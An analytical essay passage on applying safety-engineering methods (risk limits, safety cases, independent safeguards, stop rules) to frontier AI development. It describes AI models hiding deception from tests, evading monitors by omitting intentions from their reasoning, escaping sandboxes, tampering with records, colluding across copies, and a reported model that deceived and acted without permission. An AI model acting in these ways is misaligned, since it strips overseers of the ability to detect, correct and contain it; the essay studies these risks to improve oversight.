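A specification could instead list what the system must not do. Byrnes replies that a capable system would find loopholes in any list it followed to the letter, and that if developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of rules. That goes a little too far, since even a well-meaning employee needs detailed rules about subjects such as medical privacy, but making the list longer does not motivate a system to follow it.

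An AI system that could seize power has to behave well the first time it gets the chance, and Byrnes considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for achieving that. But he complains that nobody knows how to apply them to AGI, and that companies are racing to build it anyway.

Some of Byrnes's readers defended a more modest use of engineering. One noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, on topics from medical advice to bioweapons. Another suggested making a model resist certain kinds of hacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this second idea to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track, where it might work 99.99% of the time and still crash at high speed in cold rain.

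A more promising approach, based on Leveson's work, is to specify the outcomes engineers want to prevent and the conditions that make those outcomes possible, instead of everything a system does. For example, if lightning would destroy a machine, engineers can keep it indoors during thunderstorms. For an AI model in training, one such condition is a live internet connection, which a developer can remove without understanding how the model works. Removing the connection is harder after release, because customers want a model that can use the internet.

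Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, pin down which parts of engineering practice are missing. Drawing on long experience with safety-critical software, they divide the process into eight steps. Engineers

1. describe the system's surroundings,
2. state what the system must do,
3. look for hazards,
4. write safety requirements,
5. check that the requirements deal with every hazard,
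6. specify how the system will work,
7. verify that it works that way, and
8. argue in a safety case that all of this is enough.

The first five steps are difficult for a company that trains a general-purpose model because it doesn't know which products will use the model. The next two are difficult because nobody understands in detail how a trained network works. The safety case therefore has little support. Bloomfield and Rushby note that no modern airliner has crashed because of a mistake in step 7. The accidents stem from flawed requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, so even aircraft engineers find it hard to write a good specification.

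Achiam's approach therefore suits a chatbot that answers medical questions much better than a system that runs a company.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model might behave better when it is being tested, unlike a mechanical part such as a relief valve. The engineer writing for MIRI describes tests that give a model an apparent chance to deceive its trainers. If the model tries to deceive them, the trainers have found a problem. But if they then train it to pass the test, they may teach it to hide the deception, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

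Suppose 100 versions of a model would deceive their users, and a test detects 90 of them. If the developer discards those 90, ten deceptive versions remain. If the developer instead retrains the 90 until they pass, and this makes 60 honest but teaches the other 30 to evade the test, 40 deceptive versions remain and the test can't detect any of them.

Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds" for this recognition, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

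Tests can also miss dangerous behavior that a model isn't concealing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's November 2026 warning that single-question tests may not reveal how models behave in real use. A model might refuse a harmful request and then comply after the user rephrases it several times.

### When to assume the worst

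Suppose reviewers catch 99% of the harmful actions an AI system might take. If the system makes harmful mistakes at random, reviewers miss 1 in 100 of them. But a system that is trying to do harm and can predict what reviewers will miss can choose its actions from the remaining 1%, so reviewers may catch nothing.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks worst-case planning is right in that situation, but in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* he warns that people mix up several different reasons for it.

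| Reason to plan for the worst | When it applies | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary is looking for weak points | A hostile AI system or person can choose among many actions | It is an odd action, but an adversary would pick it |
| Most possible outcomes are bad | Nothing is aiming at harm, but good outcomes are rare | It isn't far-fetched, so let's argue about the odds |
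| A solution to the hard case also covers easier ones | Researchers want a method that works generally | Perhaps, but a method that works here should work elsewhere |
| Effort makes the most difference there | Catastrophe seems less likely than not | Yes, but our work matters most in that case |
| Many unlikely things could each cause a disaster | All of them have to go well | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing |

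Shlegeris says he has confused the first two himself. Training is not aimed at producing a dangerous model. If 1 in 1,000 of the models it might produce would be dangerous and pass every test, the chance of getting such a model is about 1 in 1,000, and making them rarer lowers the risk. Once a dangerous model exists, though, blocking nine of its ten escape routes achieves little, because it can take the tenth.

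To work out where effort matters most, Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research advances. A small advance then raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance already reached. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises the chance about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. Someone who thinks success is likely should therefore prepare for a future that is harder than expected, while someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain should work on futures that are easier than expected.

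Traditional safety engineers rely mostly on the last reason in the table, because hazards such as corrosion involve no adversary searching for the weakest valve. If a hundred independent dangers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%. AI developers have that problem too, and may also face an adversary.

### Risk limits and residual risk

A company that uses severity classes as aviation does has to say how bad each kind of failure would be, estimate how often it will happen, and compare the estimate with a limit. AI companies have started to define severity. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company policies that aim to keep the risk from advanced models at an acceptable level. But *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticises the numbers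 that define a catastrophe as lacking rigorous justification, focusing mainly on the first version of Anthropic's policy.

Probability is harder. Companies mostly measure what a model can do, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call a source of risk, not a measure of it. They cite a formula for misuse that has three parts:

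P(harm) = P(model has the ability) × P(someone misuses it) × P(misuse causes harm)

Multiplying hypothetical chances of 50%, 10% and 2% gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. A company's tests mostly inform the 50% figure. Even if the test results raised that figure to 100%, the estimated risk would only double, while either of the other figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The MIRI engineer wants AI companies to publish an estimate of residual risk anyway, and thinks a company that risks everyone's life owes people that estimate. The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published anything like it.

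The engineer's rough calculation starts from a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5–10%. An international ban on superintelligence might cut that by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together, these would leave a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000. Even 1 in 20,000 is more than 16 times the limit that Compton reportedly set for igniting the atmosphere. NASA accepts a higher risk, up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts volunteer to take it.

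An AI company that keeps training has already judged the risk acceptable, and outsiders can't challenge that judgement without seeing it. The company could object that any risk estimate it published would be made up. This is a serious objection, since the summary of the Reactor Safety Study made shaky figures look more reliable than they were. Even so, publishing a wide range with its assumptions would be better than publishing no estimate.

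Existing risk limits can't simply be extended to human extinction. When the physicist Kent scaled up the British limit for nuclear waste to the whole population, the result was so strict that no argument by fallible people could, on its own, show that it had been met. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, and suggest that the "as low as reasonably practicable" test eases the problem. It is hard to see how the test helps, since no cost of prevention is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, and someone still has to choose a limit.

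The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to set their criteria in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. These commitments constrain companies, but two companies can meet them with very different criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses EU and Californian rules, applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, where they might get around human oversight.

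Bloomfield and Rushby worry that commitments focused on the worst cases will miss small harms that AI repeats on a vast scale. Road traffic is a good reason to take this seriously, because a single crash rarely kills more than a few people, yet crashes kill more than a million people worldwide each year.

### Independent safeguards

Defence in depth requires safeguards that fail for different reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection that include sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, and monitors, which check its reasoning and actions. OpenAI relies most on these two during training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned. Several times in 2026, AI models escaped test environments that their developers had assumed would contain them. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has teams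 of its strongest models try to break out.

Alignment training, monitors and sandboxes are only partly independent layers of protection. OpenAI's monitors work better when a model states its intentions in its written reasoning. A model that learned to deceive might also learn to leave its intentions out, and then both its alignment training and the monitor would have failed for the same reason. A sandbox doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but a model with strong hacking skills might get through it and then tamper with the records. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend keeping records in storage that nobody can overwrite.

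One of Byrnes's readers suggests treating a data centre full of AI systems like an institution made of unreliable people. If 1 copy in 1,000 misbehaves and three copies must approve every action, the chance that all three misbehave is 1 in a billion if they fail independently. But if even 1% of failures affect every copy at once, the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000. Shared failures are likely because copies of one model have had the same training, and the copies might also cooperate with each other.

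Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a separate guard, like the conventional monitor that could check a neural network in an aircraft. In 2024 they found that none of the AI safety frameworks they examined mentioned guards. They also found that companies mostly dealt with problems by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI's newer sandboxes and monitors partly address that criticism.

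Touzet and colleagues compared five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. AI developers can't yet give strong guarantees because they can't trace how a model's behaviour follows from its design. Touzet and colleagues call for more research on provably safe AI systems.

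### Margins

AI developers have no expected load to multiply, as bridge designers do, so their closest equivalent to a safety margin is to act before a model's abilities reach a dangerous level. If an ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every two months, the ability can grow by about 40% between tests, so the company should add safeguards when a model reaches about 70% of the dangerous level.

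OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring to all use of its then unreleased model Astra with tools once it concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, without waiting for proof that it did.

This kind of margin is less dependable than extra steel, because a model that scores well below a limit may be hiding some of its ability, or may become much more capable with a new tool. Byrnes adds that gradual progress doesn't make the next step safe. For example, testing a bomb at a tenth of its full size and then at a fifth doesn't show that the full-size bomb won't ignite the atmosphere.

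Safety margins also become harder to justify as they grow. A reader who has worked on large cloud-computing systems told Byrnes that beyond about 99.9% reliability, the drawbacks of each further improvement grow faster than the benefits. These drawbacks include leaving out features and losing the ability to make changes quickly, which competing AI companies will find hard to accept.

### Safety cases

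Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them. In a safety case, the company that builds a system has to argue that the system is safe enough for a stated use, which gives the company more freedom than a fixed rule would. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for advanced AI, where "safe enough" would mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. In their sketches of safety cases, researchers at Anthropic said that the argument should ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

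That is a demanding standard. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

To reach 99.9%, each claim would have to be about 99.99% certain. A false claim does not necessarily lead to disaster, so the remaining 10% is not the chance of catastrophe. But Bloomfield and Rushby think that tests of a model's behaviour alone give very low confidence, and most of the available evidence comes from such tests.

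Feakins and colleagues at the University of York say that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers begin a safety case when they start to design a system and update the case until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly argued that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it passed its flight tests. For an AI model, those decisions include what data to train it on and whether to use a design that makes its reasoning harder to read.

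The criticism is fair, and some of it is easy to act on. However, Feakins and colleagues' example safety case is only an outline, so it doesn't show that a better method would produce a convincing argument about a model that nobody understands.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the argument at an earlier stage, proposing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Under its guidelines, which do not cover deployment, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should test sandboxes against partly trained models. By November, OpenAI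 said it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review these decisions, and Business Standard reports that much of the industry's testing still takes place inside the companies. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to find it safe. Leveson made a similar criticism of safety cases in 2011, arguing that people who set out to prove a system safe overlook evidence against it. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing some of this by letting anyone attach a doubt, which they call a defeater, to any step of a safety case's argument. The author must then refute the doubt or accept it as a residual risk. Companies could do this now, without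 waiting for a theory of how neural networks work.

### Stop rules

A stop rule needs a trigger that people can detect in time and someone willing to act on it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a version for AI in which a company must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a dangerous ability, or else delay the model. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure that users can't easily get that help. People who disagree about how soon models will have such abilities can still agree on the rule.

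A company can also rewrite its own rule when the rule starts to hurt its business. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. But an inspector would not let a refinery run an unsafe unit because a rival was doing so, and no inspector enforces a voluntary pledge.

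In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking abilities as reasons for tightening its safeguards.

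In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and product quality therefore called for the same decision, which makes it weaker evidence of restraint than if the two had conflicted. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic could hold back its most capable models because it was ahead, which fits the idea that companies pause more readily when they are in the lead.

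OpenAI can also now stop its models faster. In August it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a serious violation seemed likely, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore misbehave for an hour before it was paused. The monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. By November, OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and training stopped automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The 35 seconds do not include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

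OpenAI's rule for AI that improves itself is much vaguer. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", which is too imprecise to serve as the trigger for a stop rule.

### Safeguards that postpone a failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safeguards could make an AI catastrophe worse. They compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground when she asks for it. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death.

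1. A serious AI failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safeguards delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

A failure here means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The argument doesn't apply to aircraft maintenance checklists, because they don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time.

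An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safeguards will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, takes precision. Even if safeguards kept pace with the danger on average, they would sometimes fall behind.

Another approach is to accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues think this has the same weaknesses and may also delay the failure. They concede that it could still help, just as handles fixed to a cliff could give a falling climber something to grab.

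A safety assessment can also consider failures after the first. If a terrorist will attack a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village, you should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be a bigger one. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks are certain, but doubt that anyone can be that certain about later AI failures. Some suggest that people would learn from a failure, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again each time AI development resumes. This reply seems to overlook that a failure can change how people develop AI afterwards, or whether they continue at all.

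The argument does not require failure to be certain. Suppose that without safeguards, an early disaster kills 1 million people and everyone then gives up dangerous AI permanently. With safeguards, AI probably never fails, but if it does, it kills all 8 billion people. The safeguards do more harm than good if the chance of that later failure is above 1 in 8,000.

But the safeguards would be worth having if people would carry on after the early disaster, because they would suffer it and still face the later one. The value of the safeguards therefore depends mostly on whether a smaller disaster would make people stop. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are modest evidence that a company can change course after incidents that kill nobody. If so, monitors and tamper-proof records can teach people what a disaster would, with far less harm. The argument is strongest against measures that make a model look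 safer than it is, such as training it to pass a deception test, because developers may then give it more power while the problem stays hidden.
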